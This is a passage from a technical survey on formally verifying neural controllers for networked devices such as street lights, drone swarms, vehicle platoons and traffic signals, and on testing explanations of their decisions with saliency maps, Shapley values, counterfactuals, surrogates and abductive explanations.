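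Another option, which takes less computation, is to model one device in detail and treat the others as an unpredictable environment. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) gives a sound and complete method for one ReLU-controlled agent whose environment can respond to each action in a limited number of ways. The method encodes the verification problem as mixed-integer programs, explores the possible futures in parallel and reports the first violation it finds. If a neighbour can send any of three signals in each cycle, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible signal sequences over nine cycles. The method also covers sequences that the real neighbour would never send, so the violations it reports may be false alarms.

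The same work proves that, without a bound on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in every case whether such an agent can reach a given set of states.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, model several neural agents together and allow their networks to have memory. They first try bounds that are fast to compute, then an exact mixed-integer encoding. In their multi-agent test, two or four simulated agents were meant to spread out over an equal number of landmarks. Each agent had a controller network with two recurrent layers of eight neurons. The requirements covered the first agent's movements over up to nine steps, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

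Hosseini and colleagues report that the agent in that test meets the requirement to reach a landmark and stay there for a whole window of time, but fails the requirement to be at a landmark at some point in every such window. As printed, the first requirement implies the second, because any two of these windows overlap, so at least one formula or result must be wrong.

They can also prove some properties for unlimited time, although they demonstrated this only for single agents. One technique suits deadlocks particularly well. To refute "eventually φ", the verifier looks for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state without φ becoming true, since the system could then repeat the loop forever. The sleeping street is the shortest possible lasso because its next state is the same as its current one, so it refutes "eventually some light listens" in a single step.

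The printed version of the lasso search needs a correction. It reports a violation when the sets of possible states at two different times overlap, even if no single run visits the shared state twice. For example, a counter that starts at 0 or 1 and goes up by one each step can be at 1 either at the start or after one step. The search would therefore report that the counter may never reach 10, although it always does. A sound search must check that a single run returns to one of its own earlier states.

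#### Any number of identical agents

Ideally, a city could add a street light without having to repeat a proof. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, show that for certain systems, checking a property on a limited number of agents determines whether it holds for any number. Their procedure uses VenMAS, an existing verifier for systems with a fixed number of neural agents.

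The main restriction is that each agent observes only which actions have just been taken, not who took them or how many agents did. With three possible actions, an agent can observe only seven non-empty sets of actions, whether the system has 5 agents or 5,000. The agents must also be built from the same template, and the properties must concern a fixed number of steps.

Their example is a colony that needs a guard. In one version, each agent starts with 2 points of health. Guarding costs 1 point, and resting restores 1 if another agent is guarding. If nobody guards, everyone loses 2. If two agents both guard at first, each drops to 1 point and can only rest. That leaves nobody on guard, so both die. They survive if they take turns. Neither agent's rules are faulty on their own. Much like the sleeping street, the colony fails because all its members do the same thing at once.

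Some properties hold only once there are enough agents, so Kouvaros and colleagues also look for a threshold number of agents at or above which the property always holds. For street lights, this could be the number of lights a neighbourhood needs to tolerate a broken lamp. But the model assumes that every agent observes the same set of actions, so it suits devices on one shared radio channel better than a long street where each light receives signals only from its neighbours.

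### One barrier function for a whole swarm

Robots that share a floor have a simpler requirement, which is not to collide. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) extends barrier functions to groups of any size. Each robot evaluates the same function h on its own state and the states of neighbours within a sensing radius. The condition on h is the same as for a single system, except that h's rate of change also depends on how the neighbours move. If this condition holds and h is at least 0 for every robot at the start, no robots collide.

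Robots constantly enter and leave each other's range, which could make h jump. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by requiring a neighbour's influence to fade smoothly to zero at the edge of the sensing radius. This lets them prove that a single valid h guarantees safety for any number of robots.

The theorem depends on h being valid, and nobody has proved this for the h that they trained. It is a neural network, trained together with the controller on groups of eight robots, and Zhang and colleagues call its formal verification difficult, if not impossible. Everything they report about the trained system is therefore a test result:

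| Test | Robots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, increasingly crowded | up to 1,024 | over 80% of robots never collided, even with more than 1,000 |
| Simulation with 128 obstacles, more space per robot | 256 and 1,024 | over 98% reached their goals without a collision |
| Real drones swapping places | 6 | no collisions in 32 trials |
| Real drones swapping places around fixed obstacles | 6 | all 8 trials succeeded |

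Up to a fifth of the robots in the crowded simulations may have collided, which would be unacceptable on a pavement. The drone results are better, but 32 successes are too few to rule out rare failures. They support a safety rate of only about 91% by the formula for safe runs given earlier, and only for that layout. A single program on a laptop also computed the commands for all the drones 50 times per second, so the flights didn't test what happens when each robot runs on its own clock.

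Each robot relies on the others to follow the same policy. A rival controller in the simulations instead predicted that neighbouring robots would keep their current speed. They often didn't, and that controller had more collisions. A delivery robot that meets another company's robot could also mispredict the other robot's movements, whichever controller it uses.

Safe robots also don't always reach their goals. Fewer did as the space filled up, and Zhang and colleagues suspect deadlocks that the simple goal-seeking part of the controller can't resolve. A controller trained by reinforcement learning got nearly all its robots to their goals, but with more collisions.

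### Certificates that include arrival

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, aim to prove both safety and arrival, and they run a formal verifier on the trained networks. Each device i has a barrier function for safety and a Lyapunov function Vᵢ, which measures how far it is from its goal. Vᵢ doesn't have to fall all the time. It may rise because of the neighbours, as long as

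dVᵢ/dt ≤ λᵢᵢVᵢ + the sum of λᵢⱼVⱼ over its neighbours j.

The numbers λᵢⱼ form a matrix. If its off-diagonal entries are at least 0 and all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, some weighted sum of the Vᵢ falls exponentially, so every device approaches its goal. The eigenvalue condition limits how strongly the devices may disturb one another.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated platoon, a line of vehicles that follow a leader and share their positions and speeds by radio. Training and verification with the tool Marabou took about 37 minutes for three following vehicles and two hours for six. The process timed out with 30 or 300 vehicles, so they reused the three-vehicle controllers and certificates for the larger platoons, which took no extra time.

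As printed, their theorem doesn't cover reusing a certificate for 3 vehicles on a system of 300. It requires each device in the new system to correspond to a different device in the verified one, so the new system can't be larger.

Letting several new devices correspond to the same old one would not be enough to certify arrival. Suppose each device in a row has λᵢᵢ = −0.6, and λᵢⱼ = 0.4 for the devices directly beside it. The largest eigenvalue is −0.2 for two devices and about −0.03 for three, so the certificate is valid. For four devices it is about +0.05, and the certificate fails, although every device has the same kind of neighbourhood as before. The barrier part is less fragile because it requires only the off-diagonal condition, which doesn't depend on the length of the row. A platoon in which each vehicle reacts only to the one ahead also avoids the problem, because its eigenvalues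 are the diagonal entries.

Two other assumptions matter on a real road. The verifier uses a learned model of the vehicles. The proof allows for the largest model error found on a grid of states, but the error could be larger between grid points. Zhou and colleagues also leave communication delays and outside disturbances to future work. The safety margin, measured by average time to collision, rose only modestly, from 27.4 seconds with the original controller to 27.9 seconds, while the error in tracking the desired speed grew by about 12%.

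### Traffic signals at neighbouring junctions

Zhang, Zhou, Hosseini and their colleagues tested their methods on robots, vehicles and simulated agents, but not on traffic signals. The published results for Beijing's linked junctions are averages and don't provide guarantees. What an engineer can guarantee depends mainly on how many junctions a requirement involves.

The ban on conflicting greens applies to each junction separately, so if it is proved for every junction, it holds for all of them together. An engineer can also enforce the ban without verifying the neural network, by letting it choose only from a list of legal phases (a phase is a set of movements that have green at the same time). In the United States, signal cabinets usually also contain a separate conflict monitor, which switches the junction to flashing lights if conflicting greens appear.

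A limit on waiting time is also local. Suppose a junction has four phases, the network may hold each one for up to 30 seconds, and each change takes 5 seconds. If the program makes the network serve every phase once before repeating any, a phase may come first in one round and last in the next. Its longest red then lasts six other phases and seven changes, or 215 seconds. With a fixed order, the longest red is three phases and four changes, or 110 seconds. Both limits hold whatever the network outputs, but the fixed order gives the network less freedom to respond to traffic.

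Queues that reach back into the previous junction are harder, because they involve at least two controllers. For example, four one-way streets might form a loop around a block, each with room for 20 cars. Each junction may release at most 10 cars per cycle into the next street, and only if that street holds 10 or fewer at the start of the cycle. If no cars enter from driveways and the sensors count correctly, this rule keeps every street within its 20-car limit. Each junction can follow the rule on its own, so the proof works for any number of junctions.

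But suppose all four streets hold 11 cars, and the car at the front of each queue needs to continue around the block. If every junction follows the rule that prevents overflow, none can release a car, and traffic is deadlocked. To prove that traffic keeps moving, an engineer therefore has to analyze the whole loop or add a rule that keeps at least one street from filling up.

### Joint model, compositional proof or statistical testing

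A small joint model is worth building first, even for a large network. Three street lights are enough to expose the deadlock, and checking them takes almost no time. The model should include lost messages, separate clocks and restarts, because a simulator with one shared clock leaves these out. Finding no fault with three devices doesn't rule one out with 18, unless a theorem such as that of Kouvaros and colleagues applies.

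A compositional proof, which combines checks on single devices, is the best option for a large network when each device affects only a few neighbours and the requirement is that something bad never happens. Requirements on collision avoidance, room temperatures and queue limits are of this kind. Requirements that something good eventually happens must be checked separately, because a rule that keeps every device safe can also bring them all to a halt. If the engineer can't find an assumption that two neighbouring devices both satisfy, the design may be at fault. Making the devices depend less on each other, for example by having a light ignore signals when its own sensors work, may be easier than finding a cleverer proof.

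Statistical testing suits requirements about averages or shares, such as "90% of lamps are lit", and networks that are too large or irregular for a proof. Each run of the whole network counts as one trial, even in a simulation with 1,024 robots, because one robot's swerve affects the next. Tests should also deliberately start from difficult combinations of device states, such as every receiver being off after a power cut. If random starts turned each of 18 receivers off independently with probability one half, all of them would be off in only about one run in 262,000.

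## Explaining decisions after the fact, and testing the explanation

A resident who sees a street light on over an empty street at 3 a.m. wants to know why it is on and what would turn it off. The operator who takes the call has to decide whether to override the controller. An engineer wants to know whether the network has a flaw that retraining could remove. If somebody is hurt under an unlit lamp, an investigator asks what caused the failure and whether the lamp would have been lit without that cause.

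One explanation rarely serves all four. "The receiver was on" may be what the engineer needs, but it is useless to the resident, and it may also be wrong. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) points out that most explanation methods are heuristic and do not guarantee a correct result. Some explanations come with a proof, but the rest need testing.

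### Rules read from a log

The simplest method is to run the controller, record its inputs and outputs, and look for a short rule that fits the record. Nascimento and Lucena interpreted such a log to mean that a working street light comes on if it detects a person or receives a signal of 0.5. The part about the signal is based on rule 8 in their paper, in which it is dark, nobody is moving, the receiver is on, the signal is 0.5 and the lamp is dim.

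Their reading fits all four printed rules, but so does another, in which the lamp is lit if there is motion, or if it is dark and the receiver is on. The log can't distinguish the two readings because a light can receive a signal only while its receiver is on. None of the printed rules covers the case that would decide between them, in which the receiver is on in the dark with no motion and no signal.

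Running the network on that case settles it. When the signal drops from 0.5 to 0, the lamp value rises from 0.402 to 0.419, so the lamp is still lit. The derivative shows that this isn't a quirk of one input:

dy/dr = 0.85h0(1 − h0) − 0.12h1(1 − h1)

For inputs between 0 and 1, the bounds found earlier are at least 0.054 for h0(1 − h0) and at most 0.25 for h1(1 − h1). The derivative dy/dr is therefore at least 0.015 everywhere, so a stronger signal always lowers the lamp value. The lamp lights because the receiver is on.

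The light would keep its receiver on for the next cycle even without the signal, because the listening value would be 0.581, which is inside the range that the log records as "listen". The signal therefore doesn't help indirectly in this way either.

The log was accurate, but it was a mistake to infer a cause from two things that occurred together. This result applies only to the printed weights, and a device running other weights could behave differently. For rule 8, neither rounding in those weights nor the disputed sign in the squashing function can reverse the result.

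The reading is also imperfect as a plain prediction, matching the network on 21 of the 24 input combinations that can occur. It wrongly predicts a dark lamp in the deciding case above, and a lit one when a signal of 0.5 arrives at dusk or in daylight without motion. Elsewhere in the paper, Nascimento and Lucena describe the physical lights as coming on for any signal other than 0, which matches only 18 of the combinations. The reading matched all four cases in the printed log, but that was a poor guide to its overall accuracy, especially since one of the cases it misses may be common on an empty street at night.

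### Scoring the inputs

Other methods give each input a score for its part in a decision. Gradient saliency scores each input by how fast the output would change if that input rose slightly. For camera images, software draws the scores as a heat map over the image. Related methods blur a patch of the image or mask an object and measure the change in the output.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a decision with a set N of n inputs, the score of input i is

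φᵢ = the sum, over every set S of the other inputs, of |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. The score for input i is the average change in the output when i is switched from its baseline value to its actual value, taken over every order in which the inputs could be switched.

Rule 8 again serves as the example, with a dark, empty street and the receiver off as the baseline. Only p and r differ from that baseline. The lamp value is 0.343 with neither switched, 0.419 with p alone, 0.323 with r alone and 0.402 with both. Switching p adds 0.076 before r is switched and 0.079 after, which averages 0.078. Switching r subtracts 0.020 before p is switched and 0.017 after, which averages −0.019. The two scores add up to 0.059, the full difference between the lamp value with both switched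 and the value with neither.

| Input | Actual value | Gradient of L | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, receiver on | 1 | +0.075 | +0.078 |
| l, ambient light | 0 | −0.054 | 0 |
| m, motion | 0 | +0.109 | 0 |
| r, signal | 0.5 | −0.037 | −0.019 |

The motion sensor has the largest gradient although nothing moved. The gradient correctly shows what would happen if the motion reading rose, but somebody could easily misread it as the reason the lamp is on. A heat map showing only the size of each score would also hide that the signal pushes the lamp value down.

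The Shapley values have the right signs, but the calculation used a signal of 0.5 with the receiver off, which the device's program never allows. The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a listening light with no signal, p scores 0 and r scores −0.017, so the scores don't explain why the lamp is lit. An exact calculation also needs the output for every subset of inputs, about two million for a traffic signal with 21 inputs, so tools such as SHAP usually estimate the scores.

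Researchers have often drawn conclusions from saliency maps that the maps can't support. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found 46 claims about an agent's behaviour that rested on saliency maps, only three of which came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of this kind by changing the game. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, a saliency map had highlighted the area around a gap in the wall, suggesting that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. When they moved the whole wall sideways, the gap was still there but the saliency pattern changed. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was highly salient. Altering the score changed how well the agent played, by an amount that depended on the type of alteration, but the maps that were supposed to explain this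 behaviour stayed much the same. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses, which seems right for device controllers too.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to a different outcome. For rule 8, a program can find such explanations by trying every change to a single input. The lamp would have been off at dusk or in daylight, with a signal of 1, or with the receiver off (which also removes the signal). "If no signal had arrived" isn't on the list, so this method would have revealed the mistaken reading of the log.

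All of these counterfactuals are true, and somebody has to choose which to show. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) automates the choice for rooms that run on written rules. Its program finds the rules that produced the unwanted state and those that could have produced the wanted one. It computes the changes needed to block the first or trigger the second, and discards changes that nobody can make, such as different weather. It ranks the remaining options higher if they require few changes, concern recent events, have little effect on other devices and undo something unusual.

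Their own example shows why the output needs a test. Alice wonders why a lamp is on. Two active rules turn it on, one after 5 p.m. (priority 4) and one after sunset (priority 2). A third rule, with priority 3, turns it off if the room is empty. The program explains that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. This is wrong, because the highest-priority active rule wins. Whether high or low numbers mean high priority, one of the two "on" rules outranks the "off" rule, so the lamp would have stayed on.

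Trapp and colleagues showed 17 people six puzzling scenes and asked them to rank a counterfactual explanation, an ordinary causal explanation and no explanation. Participants preferred neither kind of explanation overall. They rated the causal wording clearer (4.24 out of 5, against 2.94 for counterfactuals) and the content about equally useful (3.53 against 3.65). They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactuals when they wanted to change something. That fits the resident's case, though the participants were personal contacts and had been told that every explanation was correct. The study measured preferences and could not show whether people would notice a false explanation.

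A learned controller has no written rules to search, so the program has to search the network's inputs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactuals to reinforcement learning only in simple settings, such as grid worlds and Atari games.

### Simpler models that imitate the network

A surrogate is a simpler model trained to imitate the network. For the street light, a decision tree with four questions is enough:

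1. Is there motion? If so, the lamp is lit.
2. If not, is it dark? If it isn't, the lamp is off.
3. If it is dark, was the receiver on? If it wasn't, the lamp is off.
4. If it was, is the signal 1? If so, the lamp is off, and otherwise it is lit.

This tree matches the network on all 24 combinations because it was built from all of them. For a larger controller, an engineer has to sample states. If the sample comes only from the network's own runs, a small error by the tree can lead to a state that the network never reached, and for which the tree had no training examples.

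VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, deals with this by repeatedly refitting the tree. It fits a tree to the network's decisions and lets the tree control the system. It then records what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches, adds those states to the data, and fits the tree again. It gives extra weight to states in which a wrong action would have serious consequences.

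Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, replace the tree with a short formula. The formula scores each signal phase from measurements such as queue pressure (the difference between the queues before and after the junction). The phase with the highest score gets green. A language model proposes formulas, a review step rejects those that break basic traffic principles, and an optimiser then adds a constant for each phase to bring the formula's choices closer to the network's. The search keeps formulas that both agree with the network and control traffic well.

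The table gives each kind of controller's averages over 35 combinations of road network and traffic. "Agreement" is the share of decisions in which the formula and the neural network chose the same phase.

| Network | Agreement | Travel time under the formula, compared with the network |
|---|---|---|
| EcoLight, may only keep the phase or move to the next | 0.84 | 18.1% longer |
| MPLight | 0.73 | 0.5% shorter |
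| CoLight | 0.71 | 11.5% shorter |
| TinyLight | 0.64 | 8.4% longer |
| FRAP | 0.63 | 11.8% shorter |
| EcoLight, may choose any phase | 0.48 | 22.7% shorter |

The formula with the highest agreement had the longest travel times. Xie and colleagues attribute this to switching errors that accumulate over a run, so 84% agreement on single decisions can still produce quite different traffic. When they selected formulas for agreement alone, average agreement rose only from 0.64 to 0.68, but travel times went from 7.6% shorter than the network's to 14.1% longer.

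Agreement rates also need a baseline. At one junction in Hangzhou, a formula agreed with the MPLight network on 93% of decisions. MaxPressure, a classic hand-written rule not fitted to the network, agreed on 81%, although its travel time was 21% longer. Xie and colleagues measured agreement on the same runs they had used to tune the formula's constants, so the formula may agree less often on new traffic.

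A formula that disagrees with the network on half its decisions explains the network poorly, but it may be a good replacement if it moves traffic faster. If a city installs the formula, people can read the rule that runs the signal. One set of formulas needed about 47 bytes of stored numbers on average, compared with 5,476 for the network. Engineers can also directly verify some simple surrogates, such as decision trees.

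### Effects that arrive later

Suppose the light has its receiver on at 3 a.m., with no motion and no signal. If we compare it with a light whose receiver is off, the Shapley calculation attributes the whole difference of 0.076 to p. That is correct for this one decision, but p only records that the light kept its receiver on in the previous cycle, which it did because the receiver had been on in the cycle before that.

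The chain of causes behind a decision can go back hours. If somebody walks past at 11 p.m. while the receiver is off, the listening value is 0.569, which is within the logged range for "listen", so the receiver comes on. The light then keeps listening and stays dim, provided that its own glow doesn't reach its sensor and no neighbour sends a signal of 1. If a resident asks why the light is dim at 3 a.m., the answer is that somebody walked past at 11. Scoring the inputs at 3 a.m. can't reveal this, but replaying the night without the passer-by would.

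*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) instead predicts possible futures to help an operator decide whether to follow a traffic-signal controller. Its method, SPOT, samples the controller's choice 100 times in the current state, simulates each distinct choice, and repeats this for three levels. It then compares the most likely future with the second most likely and advises the operator to trust the controller, watch it or intervene.

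In their test, a stationary car blocked a lane upstream of the sensors for ten minutes. The queue built up where the sensors couldn't detect it, so the controller's inputs looked normal and its decision, as explained by SHAP, seemed reasonable. Shortly after the blockage began, SPOT advised the operator to switch to another phase.

The example shows what a score for one moment leaves out, but it is weak evidence that SPOT detects such problems. The advice came about ten seconds after the car stopped, and Gozlan and Goldman report no matching run without the car, so the advice may have been unrelated to the car. The simulator also already contained the stationary car, whereas on a real street somebody would first have to add it to the simulator. Three five-second decisions cover only 15 seconds, and no operators have yet tested the system in a study.

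A summary of the whole policy can help an engineer who doesn't yet know which decision to ask about. Gozlan and Goldman cite Amir and Amir (2018), whose HIGHLIGHTS method selects the states where the choice of action matters most and shows what the agent does there. For a traffic signal, these might be moments when one phase would clear a queue and another would block the junction. The summary is useful for finding odd behaviour, but it may miss failures that build up through many unimportant decisions.

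### Explaining several devices together

When several devices contribute to an outcome, testing the effect of removing each one alone can wrongly blame none of them. Suppose a street has room for 10 more cars and two junctions each release 15 into it. The street would still have overflowed if only one junction had released its cars, so this test blames neither. Shapley values, calculated for junctions instead of inputs, give each half the blame. *MACIE* (2025) found that the two ways of assigning credit differed by up to 15.9% when agents interacted strongly.

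Correlations between devices can mislead too. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SICA, a method for judging whether agents cooperate or compete by how their rewards vary together over many simulations. Two junctions on one road could have matching rewards only because both get busy at rush hour.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) explains the policies of robots that act on their own local observations, without a shared clock. Their earlier method, in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), assumed a central controller that observes everything. The new method merges the robots' lists of completed tasks wherever robots shared a task, producing a diagram whose arrows show which tasks came before others. If no path connects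 two tasks, their order is unknown.

The method uses many such diagrams to answer questions of the form "When do these robots do this task?", "Why don't they do it now?" and "What do they do next?" It searches for the shortest logical formula that distinguishes states in which the robots complete the task from all other states. The explanation uses "may" for conditions whose order is unknown, as in "task B may need to be completed".

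For nine search-and-rescue robots with seven tasks, a diagram had 8 nodes, while separate graphs for each robot had 534 in total. This comparison favors the diagrams, because each diagram covers a single run and the graphs cover 100. Those 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. With four warehouse robots and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question listed 153 possible conditions and no certain ones, which made it hardly usable.

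Still, the method helped people answer questions. Twenty participants got an average of 4.25 of 6 questions right with the diagrams and 3.1 with the separate graphs. In a second study, 21 participants did significantly better with the method on all three types of question. Both groups were recruited through university mailing lists, and the comparison method was adapted from one for single robots. Like the street-light rules, the formulas come from observed runs, so an answer that task A "must" come first may describe only what came first in those runs.

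### Whether explanations help people

Engineers often need to find out what goal a controller is actually pursuing. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people do this, using 100 participants and the game Ms. Pacman. The researchers trained agents for four goals, one of which was to lose a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a game state with an explanation and picked the agent's goal, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions for each kind of explanation.

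| Explanation | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

The two explanations that cover a stretch of time did best, although much of the reward forecast's lead came from the agent whose goal was to die, the only one with negative rewards. People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but with the description they were right about half as often, and their most confident answers were less accurate than guessing.

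Some participants said the instructions confused them, and a city engineer would know more about the device than these participants knew about the agents. But a second study supports the same conclusion. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), explanations that people could act on significantly raised their scores on a task. A survey alone might have suggested that these explanations were no better than no explanation, or than placebo explanations, which look like explanations but have no useful content.

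*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies that found conflicting results on trust, understanding and performance, mainly because the studies measure them in different ways. The safest course is to test an explanation on the people who will use it, with the decision they will have to make.

### Tests to run before accepting an explanation

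1. **Turn the explanation into a prediction that could fail.** "The signal lights the lamp" becomes "without the signal, this lamp goes off". If nobody can name a result that would prove an explanation wrong, an engineer should treat it as a guess.

2. **Change the named cause and nothing else.** Running the network once is enough for a single decision. For a delayed effect, replay the whole run in a simulator with the cause removed. The altered inputs must be ones that the device can produce, so switching the street light's receiver off also means setting the signal to 0. If the outcome stays the same, there may be a backup cause, as with the two junctions, so try removing suspected causes together as well.

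3. **Measure agreement on states that played no part in making the explanation.** A small controller allows a check of every input. For a larger one, use separate runs and deliberately include rare conditions, such as a blocked lane or a failed sensor. Report the agreement of a simple rule alongside, and let a surrogate control the simulated system to see whether its errors build up.

4. **Repeat the tests after every retraining or change of sensors.** The four-question tree for the street light was exact. After the daylight repair tried earlier, which changed both ambient-light weights to −2, the same tree is wrong in 5 of the 24 cases, with the off/dim threshold at 0.40. All five involve motion, the part of the explanation that had seemed safest. Users may need to see what has changed, too. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes a study of different ways to demonstrate an updated policy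 to the people who gave feedback on it.

5. **Have the intended reader use it.** An operator can look at recorded situations and decide whether to override the controller, with and without the explanation, including some cases in which the controller is wrong. A resident can predict whether the lamp will come on. Count the correct answers, and record confidence separately, because an explanation that makes people surer without making them more accurate does harm.

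## Explanations that carry a proof

An explanation can pass all the tests in the last section and still fail on an input they didn't cover. A verifier can rule this out for abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of input values that were enough on their own to force the decision.

Let N be the network, v the input it received and c its decision. A set E of inputs is an abductive explanation if

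for every permitted input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in E, then N(x) = c.

The full set of inputs is always an explanation, so only smaller sets are informative. An explanation is minimal if leaving out any one of its inputs breaks the guarantee, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer inputs. Bassan and colleagues give a toy network with three yes/no inputs in which inputs 1 and 2 form a minimal explanation but not a minimum one, because input 3 suffices by itself.

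*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes a greedy algorithm that finds a minimal explanation with one verifier query per input. It starts with every input fixed and tries to release them one at a time. If the verifier proves that the decision still can't change, the input stays free. Otherwise the algorithm fixes it again. The result is minimal because a counterexample that forced the algorithm to keep an input remains valid when more inputs become free. But trying the inputs in a different order can produce a different explanation, and the one the algorithm finds may not be the smallest.

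A contrastive explanation is a set of inputs that can change the decision while all the others keep their actual values. Every abductive explanation must contain at least one input from every contrastive one, since otherwise the decision could change while the abductive explanation's inputs stayed fixed. Conversely, any set that contains an input from every contrastive explanation is an abductive explanation. If it weren't, some permitted values would match v on that set and still change the decision, and the inputs that differed would form a contrastive explanation that shares no inputs with the set. A set that overlaps every set in a collection is called a hitting set, so the minimal abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones. This is useful because small changes often flip a network's decision, which makes small contrastive explanations easy to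 find.

### The street light's minimal explanation

In rule 8 of the street light's log, it is dark, nobody is moving, the receiver is on, the signal is 0.5 and the lamp is lit. With the receiver on (p = 1) and darkness (l = 0) held fixed, the lamp values are:

| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No motion | 0.419 | 0.402 | 0.383 |
| Motion | 0.480 | 0.474 | 0.467 |

Suppose signals can only be 0 or 0.5, the only values in the printed rules, and the off/dim threshold is 0.40. If the receiver is on and it is dark, the lamp is lit in all four remaining cases, so those two facts form an explanation. Both are needed, because without motion or a signal, the lamp is off in the dark if the receiver is off (0.343), and off at dusk even if the receiver is on (0.393).

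If a signal of 1 is possible, the two facts no longer suffice, because that signal turns the lamp off when there is no motion. Fixing r at 0.5 as well restores the guarantee. Only the assumed inputs have changed, not the network or the decision.

The answer changes again under Assumption A. A signal of 0.5 can then arrive only if the receiver is on, so fixing r also fixes p.

| Possible signals | Assumption A? | Minimal explanations of rule 8 |
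|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5 | no | dark, receiver on |
| 0, 0.5 | yes | dark, receiver on; or dark, signal of 0.5 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | no | dark, receiver on, signal of 0.5 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | yes | dark, signal of 0.5 |

The last row matches the device as published. Its explanation is close to what Nascimento and Lucena read from their log and now has a proof, but it is awkward because the lamp would be lit without the signal. The signal guarantees a lit lamp only because it shows that the receiver is on. An abductive explanation proves that some facts were enough for the outcome, not that they caused it. In the second row, the explanation the resident gets depends on the greedy algorithm's order. If the algorithm tries to release p first, it returns the signal, and if it tries r first, it returns the receiver.

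The contrastive explanations in the last row are l alone and r alone. A list containing only "r" would also mislead, because raising the signal to 1 turns the lamp off but removing it doesn't. A program should therefore report the changed value along with the input.

### Explaining a run of decisions

A light's listening decision sets p for the next cycle, so explaining each cycle separately can repeat facts that follow from earlier ones. Suppose it stays dark outside and signals are 0 or 0.5. In the first cycle, somebody passes a light whose receiver is off. The lamp comes on and the light decides to listen. In the second cycle, nobody is there and the lamp is still lit. The separate explanations are "there was motion" for the first cycle and "the receiver was on" for the second. But the motion guarantees the listening decision, so it explains both cycles. The light then keeps listening,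 so the passer-by at 11 p.m. in the last section provably explains the lit lamp in every later cycle of the night.

Bassan and colleagues defined such explanations for runs of k steps. Let s₁ to s_k be the recorded states and a₁ to a_k the actions. An explanation is a list of input sets E₁ to E_k such that, for all x₁ to x_k,

if each xᵢ₊₁ can follow xᵢ after the action N(xᵢ), and each xᵢ agrees with sᵢ on Eᵢ, then N(xᵢ) = aᵢ at every step.

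The direct way to check this is to unroll the run, which means joining k copies of the network into one large one. Verification is NP-complete, so the time for a query can grow exponentially with k. A 14-step run with eight inputs per step also needs 112 queries for a minimal explanation, each on a network 14 times the original size. Bassan and colleagues compared four methods:

1. **One-shot** unrolls the whole run and explains it as a single decision.
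2. **Independent** explains each step separately and joins the results. This is sound but ignores the links between steps, so the explanation may not be minimal.
3. **Incremental** releases inputs in the first step, then the second, and so on, while all later inputs stay fixed. The earlier actions are already guaranteed, so the query can treat them as constants and needs only one copy of the network.
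4. **Reversed** looks for contrastive explanations of each step, then works backwards to check whether earlier steps could produce the changed inputs. It discards those that can't occur and computes a minimum hitting set of the rest.

They tested the methods on two navigation tasks. In GridWorld, an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Its network takes eight inputs describing the agent's position, its target and nearby obstacles, and has two layers of eight neurons. The TurtleBot robot's network takes seven lidar readings plus the distance and angle to the target, and has two layers of 32 neurons. The tests used 931 GridWorld runs of up to 14 steps and 647 TurtleBot runs of up to 8 steps. Times and sizes below are averages over the runs that each method solved within three hours per step.

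| Aim | Method | GridWorld: seconds | Inputs | Solved | TurtleBot: seconds | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | One-shot | 304 | 33 | 98% | 1,084 | 6 | 91.2% |
| Minimal | Independent | 1 | 34 | 99.9% | 1 | 24 | 100% |
| Minimal | Incremental | 1 | 18 | 99.7% | 764 | 6 | 97.1% |
| Minimum | One-shot | 405 | 14 | 29.8% | 2,228 | 6 | 27.1% |
| Minimum | Independent | 4 | 35 | 98.3% | 77 | 17 | 100% |
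| Minimum | Incremental | 1,396 | 7 | 17.9% | 637 | 6 | 28.8% |
| Minimum | Reversed | 39 | 7 | 99.7% | 267 | 5 | 96.8% |

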